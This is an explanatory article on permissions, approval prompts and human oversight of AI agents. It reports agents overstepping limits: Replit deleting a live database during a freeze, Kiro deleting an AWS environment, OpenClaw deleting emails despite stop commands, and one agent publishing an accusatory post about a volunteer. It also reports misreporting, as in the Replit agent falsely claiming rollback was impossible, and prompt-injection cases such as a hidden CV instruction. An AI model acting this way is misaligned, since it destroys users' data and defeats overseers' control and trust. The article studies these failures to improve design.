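# Human factors in AI security: permissions, approval and oversight in deployed AI systems

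## What is a person asked to do when using or overseeing an AI system?

Human factors in AI security is the study of how people affect the safety of AI systems in everyday use, and how the design of those systems helps or hinders them. Much of a system's security depends on ordinary decisions, such as which accounts to connect, whether to allow an action, and whether to believe a result. Engineers can make some of these decisions in advance, but current products leave many to the user, who usually opened the program to do other work.

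The subject draws on two older fields. Human factors, or ergonomics, developed around aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, and its researchers study how working with machines affects people's attention, memory and skill. Researchers in usable security study the same effects in people's use of passwords, encryption, warnings and access settings. Both fields have become more pressing for AI because the systems now take actions as well as answer questions.

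### Agents and the controls on them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as email, files or a command line (a text window for typing instructions to a computer). Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes or needs a person's input. The model does the reasoning, a surrounding program provides instructions and limits, and the tools let the model act on other systems. For example, a model that can read a hotel receipt cannot file it without a connection to the expenses software.

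A tool call is a single operation that an agent requests from a program or service, such as opening a file, searching an inbox or sending a message. The model only produces the request. Other software carries it out or rejects it, and people can place controls between the request and its execution.

The most basic control is a permission, which lets an agent use certain data or take certain actions. Permission to read is separate from permission to write, since reading a mailbox exposes its contents to the agent, while sending from it lets the agent contact others in the owner's name. Anthropic's Claude apps let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so a user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

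When an agent's next action "needs approval", the user sees an approval prompt, a message for allowing or denying that action. A typical prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and four options. The user can say yes once, say yes and stop further prompts for commands of that form, say yes and hand later decisions to an automated reviewer, or say no. An automated reviewer is a separate AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user.

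The second option creates a standing rule, a permission decision made in advance (allow, ask or never) that applies to later actions. For a command of this kind, Claude Code saves the rule for all future sessions in the same project, so one click can apply to weeks of work. Permission to edit files lapses when the session ends. When rules conflict, the program checks prohibitions first, then rules that require a prompt, then allowances, and applies the first match. Because the program enforces these rules, not the model, writing "never delete anything" in the instructions influences what the agent tries to do but doesn't change what it is able to do.

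Rules of this sort have gaps. A rule that refuses any command beginning with "git push", which uploads code to a shared server, misses the same operation when the agent phrases the command differently. Where a limit has to hold, Anthropic's documentation recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the guide to its Codex coding agent, distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex has no network access on the user's machine and can write only inside the current workspace. The sandbox's great advantage over an approval prompt is that it works whether or not anyone is paying attention. But an agent that answers email needs access to the mailbox, and a sandbox that allows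 this access does not separate proper messages from improper ones, so a person, or whatever stands in for one, still has to make that judgement.

Prompt injection occurs when an AI system wrongly treats text in a page, file or message as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. Language models enforce no firm boundary between instructions and data, so an action that an agent proposes may come from a stranger's email, and a user who approves it may be letting that stranger act with the user's access.

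### An invented example: the bookkeeper

In an invented case, a bookkeeper at a building-supplies firm with eleven staff has to reconcile the March supplier statements, which means checking them against the firm's own ledger. She connects an agent to her work email and the firm's shared files, then asks it to reconcile the statements, write to any supplier whose figures differ, and give her a summary at the end. The permission screen has one line about email and one about files. She is thinking of the folder of supplier statements, but the access she grants covers every file her account can open. Because she also runs the payroll, that includes wages and staff bank details.

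She turns to the VAT return, which is due that day. Over the next hour, nineteen approval prompts interrupt her. Almost all are requests to open a statement or save a spreadsheet. She reads the first few with some care, but later she clicks to allow them as soon as she recognises the box. One prompt is for an email to a timber merchant and shows the subject line and the names of two attachments. She allows that too.

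One attachment is the March payment file, which the agent found in the payroll folder and included as proof of what the firm had paid. It has supplier payments on the first sheet and wages on the second. In the email, the agent also acknowledges a debt of £1,840 that the merchant had cancelled with a credit note in February. The note is a scanned page in the bookkeeper's inbox, and the agent never matched it to the account. At five o'clock she opens the summary, finds twenty-seven suppliers in a neat table, checks three that she knows well, and schedules the £1,840 for payment with the rest. She notices the payment file only when she reads the list of sent emails and attachments below the table, two hours after the agent sent it.

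Her first difficulty was that she had not understood what the agent could access. Nobody broke in, and the software did what its settings allowed. But sending wages to a timber merchant was not part of the job, so it counts as overreach, which is an agent's action or data access beyond what the assigned task authorised. Such misunderstandings can be hard to repair in real products. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) walked through five commercial agents and found that Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, offered no way to revoke a session's access to a folder once a user had granted it.

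The prompts might have saved her, and the one that mattered named the file. But by then she was experiencing habituation, the weakening of attention to a message that a person sees repeatedly. When the messages are requests, researchers call the decline in scrutiny from having to approve many of them approval fatigue. They usually measure it by the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful or forbidden requests that a reviewer approves. She had also lost situation awareness, the knowledge of what a system is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. Someone who has not followed how the agent came to choose a file learns little from its name. The prompt could have looked exactly the same if a supplier's statement had contained a hidden instruction to send the payment file.

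The £1,840 error is a different kind of failure, in which she believed a wrong output. Overtrust is relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. Automation bias, a narrower term, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. The credit note in her inbox was such evidence, though she would have had to look for it. Checking three of the twenty-seven suppliers was a reasonable way to test the table, but it was likely to miss a single wrong row.

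Finally, the check came after the harm. The bookkeeper could still cancel the payment if she found the credit note in time, but she could not recall the email. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) holds that a person can intervene only if they have both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to act on it. The bookkeeper had control but not understanding when she saw the prompt, and the reverse was true when she read the summary.

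### Why carelessness is a poor explanation

Usable security and human factors both began with doubts about explanations like "she should have read more carefully."

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information. The last, psychological acceptability, requires an interface easy enough that people routinely apply the protection correctly. It also holds that the user's mental picture of what needs protecting should match the mechanism, because people who must translate their intentions into a very different language of settings will make mistakes. The bookkeeper pictured access to a folder of statements, but the mechanism gave access to everything her account could open. Another principle, least privilege, holds that a program should run with only the privileges its job requires, which would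 have kept the payroll folder out of reach however inattentive she was. Saltzer and Schroeder drew these principles from experience and had run no experiment on users.

*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested whether people could use PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting email. Whitten and Tygar chose PGP because its interface was good by the ordinary standards of consumer software, so if people still failed with it, those standards were not enough for security. PGP gives each person a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key that decrypts it. The twelve participants were experienced email users, but none could explain the difference between public-key and private-key cryptography beforehand. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had ninety minutes, with the manuals available, to send the candidate's secret itinerary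 to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted email.

Four of the twelve managed it. Seven at some point encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read it. Three sent the secret unencrypted. Two of them noticed at once, while the third seemed to believe that the program had encrypted the message automatically.

Twelve novices and one program are a small basis for a general law, and the exact proportion means little now. But the conditions were kinder than real life. The instructions told participants to encrypt, and an experimenter posing as a colleague sent emails that pointed out some of their mistakes. By Whitten and Tygar's own definition, security software is usable only if the people expected to use it:

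- learn reliably which security tasks they need to perform;
- can work out how to perform them;
- do not make dangerous errors; and
- are comfortable enough with the interface to go on using it.

The test largely handed participants the first of these. Nobody told the bookkeeper that connecting her files was a security task.

Two of the difficulties that Whitten and Tygar identified recur throughout work on agents. The first is that security is usually a secondary goal, so designers should not count on users being motivated to study it. The second is the barn door property, named after the proverb about locking the door once the horse has gone. After a secret has been exposed, even briefly, no one can be sure it is still secret. Even an accurate summary at the end of a task comes too late to prevent that kind of error.

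In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, in which the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness wear away, leaving the operator least ready to step in when it matters most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to agents. PGP users had too much to do from the start, whereas people using a good agent have very little to do for long stretches and then a great deal, without much warning. It is less certain how far their skills decline over months, and Mitchell and colleagues call the evidence emerging. But people can lose awareness within a single task, such as an hour spent on a VAT return.

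### Who controls which decisions

An overseer is a person expected to monitor an AI system, correct it or stop it. In many settings the overseer is not the user. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital where radiologists use an AI tool that flags possible bleeding in head scans. The radiologists are users, while the overseers are a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a decline in the tool's performance. The hospital has to appoint these overseers, train them and give them time for the work. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives a clearer example, in which a patient talks to a mental-health chatbot and staff, rather than the patient, are expected to monitor the conversation for signs of danger.

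Users of agents are normally expected to do several things at once. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users pursue their own goal while granting permissions, judging whether each step is safe and checking the result. The table shows how control over decisions is divided among the four roles.

| Role | In the bookkeeper's case | Decisions under its control |
|---|---|---|
| User | The bookkeeper | What task to set, which accounts to connect, how to answer each prompt, whether to act on the result |
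| Professional overseer | Nobody; at a larger firm, perhaps a financial controller | Whether to stop, correct or escalate work that others do with the system |
| Deploying organisation | Her employer | Which products staff may use, which limits they cannot lift, who reviews the work and with how much time and training |
| Developer | The company that makes the agent | Which permissions exist and how finely they divide, what a prompt contains, what the default settings are |

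A user can choose only among the options that the developer built and the employer left open. In Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, an organisation can switch off the mode that skips approval prompts, and its staff cannot override that setting. OpenAI gives administrators similar powers over Codex. Governments have begun to set out who is responsible for what. Singapore's framework for agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), requires clear responsibilities for developers, deployers, operators and end users, and the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Mitchell and colleagues argue that, in practice, the burden still falls almost entirely on users.

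The bookkeeper could have read the nineteenth prompt as closely as the first, but she could not have limited the agent's access to one folder if the developer had not built that option. Her employer might have given the agent a separate account that could open only the supplier statements, but in a firm of eleven people, quite possibly nobody knew there was a decision to make.

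## What has gone wrong in deployed systems?

The bookkeeper is invented, but most of her difficulties have counterparts in real products. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 published incidents by what went wrong between an AI system and the people using or encountering it.

### A study of 695 incidents

The incidents come from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which summarise reports of AI systems that caused harm or controversy. Together they held 3,754 records in June 2026. The researchers searched these by product name, by the collections' own "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. The researchers checked each one against its linked news reports and dropped 255. Of these, 135 did not involve a real agent, 52 involved no failure, and in 68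 the harm arose elsewhere, for instance in a dispute over training data.

The researchers checked a random 280 of the records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests the search missed around 230 cases in total. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the missed cases affect the counts more than the list of failure types.

Wang and colleagues use "agent" more broadly than most writing on the subject. Any system that takes in information, reasons about it and acts towards a user's goal can qualify, including chatbots, voice assistants and driver-assistance systems. They therefore split the incidents by autonomy. At low autonomy, the user takes part each time the system contributes, as in a chat. At high autonomy, the system leads, and the user only sets the task, approves proposals or looks at what it has done. There were 453 low-autonomy incidents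 and 242 high-autonomy ones. The bookkeeper's case falls in the high-autonomy group.

### Twelve failure modes

Two of the researchers first described the breakdown in each of 200 incidents. They grouped similar descriptions and, with the rest of the team, revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They arrived at twelve failure modes in three stages: while the system is working, once an error has occurred, and over prolonged use. An incident can show several modes, so the counts below add up to more than the 695 incidents.

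| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it acts | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 19 | 19 |
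| | Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it taking effect | 6 | 54 |
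| | Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and does not regain control | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | Those affected cannot undo the action, correct it or obtain a remedy | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moves away from its role or from what the user now wants | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Access granted for one purpose gradually serves others | 16 | 28 |
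| | Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once managed | 49 | 5 |

Two researchers coded 139 of the incidents separately to test how consistently they applied the definitions. Their agreement ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for unclear role, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Boundary violation is the most common mode, with 261 incidents. It is similar to overreach, but it depends on what the user thought they had delegated, which may differ from what the settings allow. If a user has unknowingly granted wide access, an agent can commit a boundary violation while staying within its permissions.

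When a system has little autonomy, the violation usually occurs within a single exchange. Snapchat's chatbot, for example, told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. With more autonomy, a system can turn a request for information into a transaction. A journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. If Operator had only been able to report what it found, the same misreading would not have led to a purchase. Another agent, whose task was to contribute code to a software project, strayed further from its task. After a volunteer rejected the code because an AI had written it, the agent searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

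Of the 60 incidents with "no timely intervention", 54 involved high-autonomy systems. One cause is speed. In 2026 a coding agent running in Cursor, a program for writing software, was doing routine work in a test environment for the firm PocketOS. It used an access token, or digital key, that had been issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete live data. The agent erased the firm's production database and the attached backups in roughly nine seconds. A person watching the screen could hardly have read the command and stopped it in that time.

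An agent can cause harm without being especially fast if it doesn't need approval to act. At a financial services firm, someone tricked a reconciliation agent into exporting 45,000 customer records by wording the request as routine administration. Nobody had to approve the export, and the system logged it only after the data had left.

In an intervention or handoff failure, by contrast, people have the chance to act, but their action does not work. Wang and colleagues made this a separate category because the two kinds of incident differed in what users could have done. An Australian telecommunications firm used a bot to send technicians to faults. The bot repeatedly dispatched them in error and continued while staff tried to stop it, at substantial cost. A pause before each dispatch might have prevented the first mistakes, but once staff noticed the problem, they needed a working stop control.

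### What changes with autonomy

All twelve failure modes occur at both levels of autonomy, but according to Wang and colleagues they take different forms. A low-autonomy failure is usually an output that somebody can still question, such as the invented references in Deloitte's A$440,000 report for the Australian government. Those references could have been checked, but nobody questioned them until after publication. A high-autonomy failure is more often a change that the agent has already made. For example, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing temporary files for one project, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

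Deployed systems can also harm people who never used them. While exploring how a gym's booking service worked, one agent removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place.

Boundary violations appear in about 38 per cent of incidents at each level of autonomy, while "no timely intervention" rises from about 1 per cent of low-autonomy incidents to 22 per cent of high-autonomy ones. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences because the collections reflect what was publicly reported rather than everything that happened. Still, the pattern fits their explanation that autonomy lengthens the gap between moments of human involvement.

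The finding that every failure mode occurs at both levels of autonomy is weaker than it sounds. The researchers built their categories from a set in which low-autonomy incidents outnumbered the others almost two to one, and they acknowledge that a different mix might have produced different categories. They also argue that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure but doesn't remove it. But no one knows how many tasks people completed safely at each level, so we cannot tell from the incidents whether closer supervision makes failures rarer or milder.

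Wang and colleagues' main claim calls for similar caution. They argue that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how a product is set up as well as on the model inside it. The egg purchase makes this plausible, but a proper test would give the same model the same task under different settings, as they recommend.

Their argument about approval steps is easier to check against individual cases. They list several ways such a step can fail: the agent can skip it, the step can be missing for the one operation that matters, the agent can inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to check it, or the reviewer can approve without looking.

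### What incident records leave out

Records based on press reports over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and events that English-language journalists noticed. A firm that catches its agent's mistake before it causes damage has little reason to publicise it. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years, so comparing them with the others also partly compares newer products with older ones.

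Neither collection has a field for the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. The study's own two-level coding is also coarse, because it groups a user who approved a plan beforehand with one who saw only a summary afterwards.

Finding out what a particular person could have done means going back to the individual reports, which often rely on one party's posts, anonymous employees or a company's statement. Journalists also often quote an agent's "confession". The PocketOS agent generated the sentence "I violated every principle I was given" in reply to a question, so it is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

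### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. According to SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the app's live database after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

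Lemkin had allowed the agent to build and change the app. Replit apps at the time used a single database for both testing and real use, so he had unknowingly given the agent access to the live data too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion to this configuration, which let the agent write to live data during a development task.

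He had also forbidden changes and declared a freeze on all code and actions. SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. A project file contained instructions for the agent to show every proposed change and wait for explicit permission, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports from his screenshots. But all of this was only text for the model to read, and no part of Replit's software enforced it.

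During the freeze, the agent queried the database, got an empty result, and ran a database command without asking. Lemkin discovered that the data was gone only when he returned to the project, and he learned the details by questioning the agent. It said it had "panicked", an explanation that deserves little weight.

The user had no chance to step in, because the command ran without an approval prompt. He could have protected the live database only by keeping the agent away from it beforehand, and he didn't know he needed to. In posts reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he wrote that there was no way to enforce a freeze on Replit, and that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he said so.

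The deletion was reversible, but Lemkin nearly missed the chance to undo it. He asked about a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, and the agent falsely told him that this was impossible because every version of the database had been destroyed. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's introductory guide already explained that a rollback covers database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, whereas a Fast Company article reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's answer. He had continued to overtrust the agent after the deletion, relying on it for advice about repairing the damage.

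Replit did not dispute the central facts. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced automatic separation of development and live databases. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes separate ways to restore each database, with seven days of history for live data on one of its paid plans. Masad also promised a mode for planning without touching the code. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the stronger change because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction.

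### The AWS outage

In mid-December 2025, a tool for tracking spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working in part of China. Amazon and some of its employees disagree about why.

*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), published in the Financial Times, gives the employees' version, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

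Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the event was brief and affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

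The two sides largely agree about permissions. Employees told Rosner-Uddin that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same access. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role (a predefined set of permissions) that was broader than expected. So the agent had the same access as the engineer, which was more than the company had intended.

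Amazon says that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, and that users configure which actions it may take. It is unclear from the public evidence whether the engineer had switched the prompts off, given broad approval in advance, or approved the deletion itself. A senior employee told Rosner-Uddin that the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention".

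A second engineer might have caught the deletion. According to the employees, such changes normally needed another person's approval, but the engineers involved did not require it. Wang and colleagues describe this as an agent inheriting its operator's standing and so bypassing a two-person check. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only after the outage, which suggests that someone with a powerful enough role could skip it before then. AWS restored the service, and the reports describe an outage lasting hours but mention no data loss.

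Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same outage. This is right about access, because the role would also have let a human delete the environment. But it doesn't explain why the deletion happened, and an engineer asked to fix a fault might well have hesitated before deleting a whole environment. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that such access needed peer review whether or not an AI was involved. Amazon's remedies, peer review and staff training, address the weakness its employees described.

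The disagreement extends to a second incident. Rosner-Uddin's sources said that Amazon Q Developer, an earlier coding assistant, was involved in another outage some months before. Amazon first told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In a later statement, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be true if the earlier incident affected only internal systems.

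In March, Fortune (2026) described internal Amazon documents, seen by other news organisations, that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference was removed before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon said that only one of the incidents under discussion involved AI, and that AI had not caused it. Wang and colleagues' study follows the employees' account of the Kiro outage, including the second disruption, so the research record now includes a claim that Amazon disputes.

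### The deleted inbox

The third case occurred in 2026. A director at Meta who works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with her own Gmail account. She had told it to "confirm before acting" (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*), but it began deleting her messages in bulk without asking her first.

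Her instruction was sensible, but like Lemkin's freeze, it was not enforced. A standing "ask" rule for deletions would have paused each one until she answered.

Unlike Lemkin, she could see the damage as it happened. She repeatedly sent commands to stop from her phone, but the agent carried on. By the time she reached her computer and shut down the program, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. Gaube and colleagues' two conditions for intervening are understanding and control. She understood at once what was wrong, but she could not control the agent from her phone.

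Elsewhere in their collection, Wang and colleagues also found that people usually regained control from outside the interface they used to instruct the system. In Germany, a man's Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was away. He could not stop it from his phone, and it stopped only when the police entered his flat and unplugged it.

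## Why do users often not know what they have permitted?

Lemkin's freeze and the OpenClaw user's "confirm before acting" were instructions that no program enforced. In other cases, a program enforces a rule that differs from what the user meant. Michael and Roesner divide a permission into three steps, and the user's meaning can be lost at any of them: the user specifies the permission, the system derives an internal rule from it, and some mechanism enforces that rule while the agent works.

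### How a wish becomes a rule

The bookkeeper asked her agent to write to any supplier whose figures differed. She took for granted that the emails would go only to suppliers, concern the March accounts, and contain no more than the supplier needed to see. Suppose that after a few prompts she decides to permit these emails in advance.

She first has to state the permission. A typical product gives her a short list of options for sending email (always allow, ask, block), and none of them mentions suppliers or attachments. According to *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), choosing "Always Allow" for an email tool silently authorises all future emails, to any recipient and with any attachment. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) describes the same problem with payments, where a user who wants to send $100 to Bob has to grant a general power to make transfers.

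A product might let a user write a permission as a sentence, such as "You may email suppliers about differences in their March statements." Before a program can check actions against this sentence, something has to turn it into a rule, and in many designs a language model does this. The rule might be "allow an email if the recipient is on the supplier list", which limits who receives the email but not what it is about or what is attached, and which still applies in April. The user may never see this rule, and remembers the permission as the sentence they wrote.

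Even a perfect rule can be hard to enforce. Suppose it forbids payroll attachments, and the program checks it whenever the agent calls the email tool. If the agent instead puts the payment file in a shared folder and gives the timber merchant access, the program never checks the rule. Enforcement is harder for agents that operate a web browser, because the controlling program may receive their actions as clicks at a position on the screen, and the same position can mean "send" on one page and "cancel" on the next. Another AI model could read the page and judge whether an email is about March, but it may judge the same case differently on another day, and a prompt injection could mislead it too.

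Michael and Roesner based their account on research proposals for letting individual users set an agent's permissions. Between April and early June 2026, they followed citations from influential papers to gather 30 candidates. They dropped nine that concerned models without tools, imposed one policy on all users, or described no concrete system. The remaining 21 were eight peer-reviewed papers, twelve preprints and one open-source program. The first author did most of the classification.

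The proposals vary widely in how much the user must specify. Five require no input and predict suitable permissions from the task or its context. Six accept ordinary language, several offer fixed choices like those on a phone, and one, AgentSpec, lets users write their own code. The less the user specifies, the more the system has to infer. When a system predicts a permission, the user has not stated anything to check it against.

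Twelve of the 21 proposals enforce their rules deterministically, so the same action under the same rule always gets the same answer. Eleven define their rules in a formal language, which removes ambiguity, and twelve keep the user's effort low. No proposal does all three. Michael and Roesner think doing all three is technically achievable because several proposals already do two. They also found a more basic omission: only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those six allow this only between sessions.

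### Misunderstanding a single choice

In 2025, private conversations on two products became public because of a failure at the first step alone. The software did exactly what users had selected.

Meta launched its Meta AI app in April of that year with a "Discover" feed of conversations that users had posted. By June, the BBC, TechCrunch and other outlets were reporting that the feed contained questions about medical conditions, legal trouble and other private matters, some from accounts that identified the person. To post a conversation, a user pressed a share button and then confirmed on a preview screen. In many apps, a share button opens a list of friends or contacts, so a user could easily press it without expecting strangers to see the conversation. Meta replied that conversations stayed private unless users chose to post them, and it later added a warning that posts were public. Journalists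 inferred users' confusion mainly from how private the posts were. Some people may have posted knowingly, and the number who did not is unknown.

ChatGPT let users share a conversation by creating a link to it. A tick box offered to make the chat "discoverable", and smaller text explained that it could then appear in web searches. In late July 2025, Fast Company reported that a Google search returned nearly 4,500 shared conversations, some with intimate personal details. OpenAI removed the option within days. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment that had given people too many chances to share things by accident, and said the company was working to remove the conversations from search results.

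Both companies could truthfully say that users had opted in. Meta kept the option and explained it better. OpenAI withdrew it, which also protects people who would not have read an explanation. Neither change could delete copies that strangers had already made.

Android users seldom read or understood permissions in a 2012 study. For *Android Permissions*, Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android phones listed everything an app wanted to access on one screen before installation, and users could accept the whole list or go without the app. In each group, 17 per cent paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3 per cent of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

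The comprehension figure matters more for agents. Most of those who answered the survey's questions could not work out what the permissions meant even when shown them directly, so a bolder screen alone would probably not have solved the problem. Android at least had a fixed list of permissions that a diligent user could learn, whereas a coding agent may ask to run a command that it has just composed and the user has never seen. However, the agent asks during a task the user has set, which gives some clue to the command's purpose that an installation screen did not.

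### Five products in mid-2026

Michael and Roesner also tested whether the settings in five commercial agents did what they appeared to do. The agents were the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode, and Codex. In late May and early June 2026, the researchers started from a clean installation or browser window and, where they could, granted each agent a little access, such as to a Gmail account made for the study or a local folder. They gave it a task that needed the access, repeated the task under every available setting, then withdrew the access and checked whether the agent could still reach the data. The products are closed-source, so the researchers could see what an agent did but usually not the rule behind it.

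The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its setting for creating drafts was "Needs approval". The browser's log recorded the request as requiring no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

The action was harmless, since a draft stays in the mailbox, and the researchers had asked for one. Many users would therefore have found a prompt annoying. But somebody who selects "Needs approval" and sees no prompt will reasonably conclude that Claude has done nothing. At the time, the only way to prevent these automatic approvals was to cut off the tool.

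Users can apparently now make Claude ask before each use of a particular connector tool, in both chat and Cowork. Connectors link Claude to outside services such as Gmail. In December 2026 Anthropic's help centre pointed users to this option, but it still listed "Needs approval" among the settings organisations can use to restrict connectors. Users who want a prompt every time have to know that "Needs approval" might not provide it.

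The label's meaning also depends on a second setting, the mode in which Claude is working, according to two unofficial guides. *2.2 Modes and Governance*, a page from a training course, says that in manual mode Claude asks before using a "Needs approval" connector. Hartherz warns in *Claude*, a developer's note on read-only access, that in auto mode "Needs approval" amounts to permission. The course page adds that even with "Always allow", Claude in auto mode decides for itself whether to go ahead with writing or deleting. Users who check the connector's settings page but forget the mode could therefore think Claude is more or less restricted than it is.

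In Claude Cowork, users could not revoke folder access they had granted. A new session started without that access, but the old one stayed in the app's history and regained its access if the user reopened it. The prompt for deleting files wrongly indicated that starting a new task would end the permission. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could end the access permanently only by uninstalling the app or by using the operating system's controls, if it had suitable ones. Anthropic tells users on its product page, *Claude Cowork*, that they choose the folders and that deleting anything needs their approval. Both statements can be true even if a user reopens a session in September and has forgotten approving deletions in it in June.

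Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list no change to folder access up to 12 November, though Anthropic could have made a fix without announcing it. In September, Anthropic began making Cowork's features available from any conversation on two paid plans, so users no longer choose a separate mode first. More people may therefore be granting folder access without having deliberately opened an agent.

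ChatGPT handled permissions very differently in its two modes. In chat mode, it required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they found no permission settings and could neither approve nor deny its actions. It did things without approval that needed permission in chat mode, such as opening Gmail. A user who had learned from chat mode that ChatGPT always asks for approval would be wrong about agent mode. These observations date from early June, and such products change quickly.

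Codex was the most transparent of the five about automated review, which was off by default and had a visible switch. But the switch applied to every tool in a session, so a user who wanted automatic approval for running tests could not keep manual approval for anything else.

The walkthroughs covered only two companies and a handful of tasks, so they cannot show how common such mismatches are. Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026), suggests that they also occur in other products. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, the survey found permissions that were too coarse, options for revoking access that were deceptive or missing, and a gap between the authorisation a user selects during an interaction and the broader one that takes effect in the system. This gap affected the bookkeeper, who approved one email at a time while her original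 connection left the whole payroll folder open.

Current products still offer some very broad choices. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a browser extension option, "Always allow actions on this site", that covers a series of different actions without further prompts. When Claude works in a Slack channel and first needs one of a user's connectors, answering "Allow" starts the work in auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude then uses the connectors as the task requires and checks back before posting anything that looks sensitive. The prompt also offers "Allow with review", but a hurried user could easily take the plain "Allow" as permission for a single action.

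### When somebody else granted the access

In an organisation, the person using an agent may not have chosen what it can access. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can authorise a connector once for everyone, and staff inherit the access when they first log in. Claude can normally reach only what the employee's own account can reach. But some custom connectors use a shared credential, which lets Claude reach whatever that credential opens, and this may be more than the employee could open alone.

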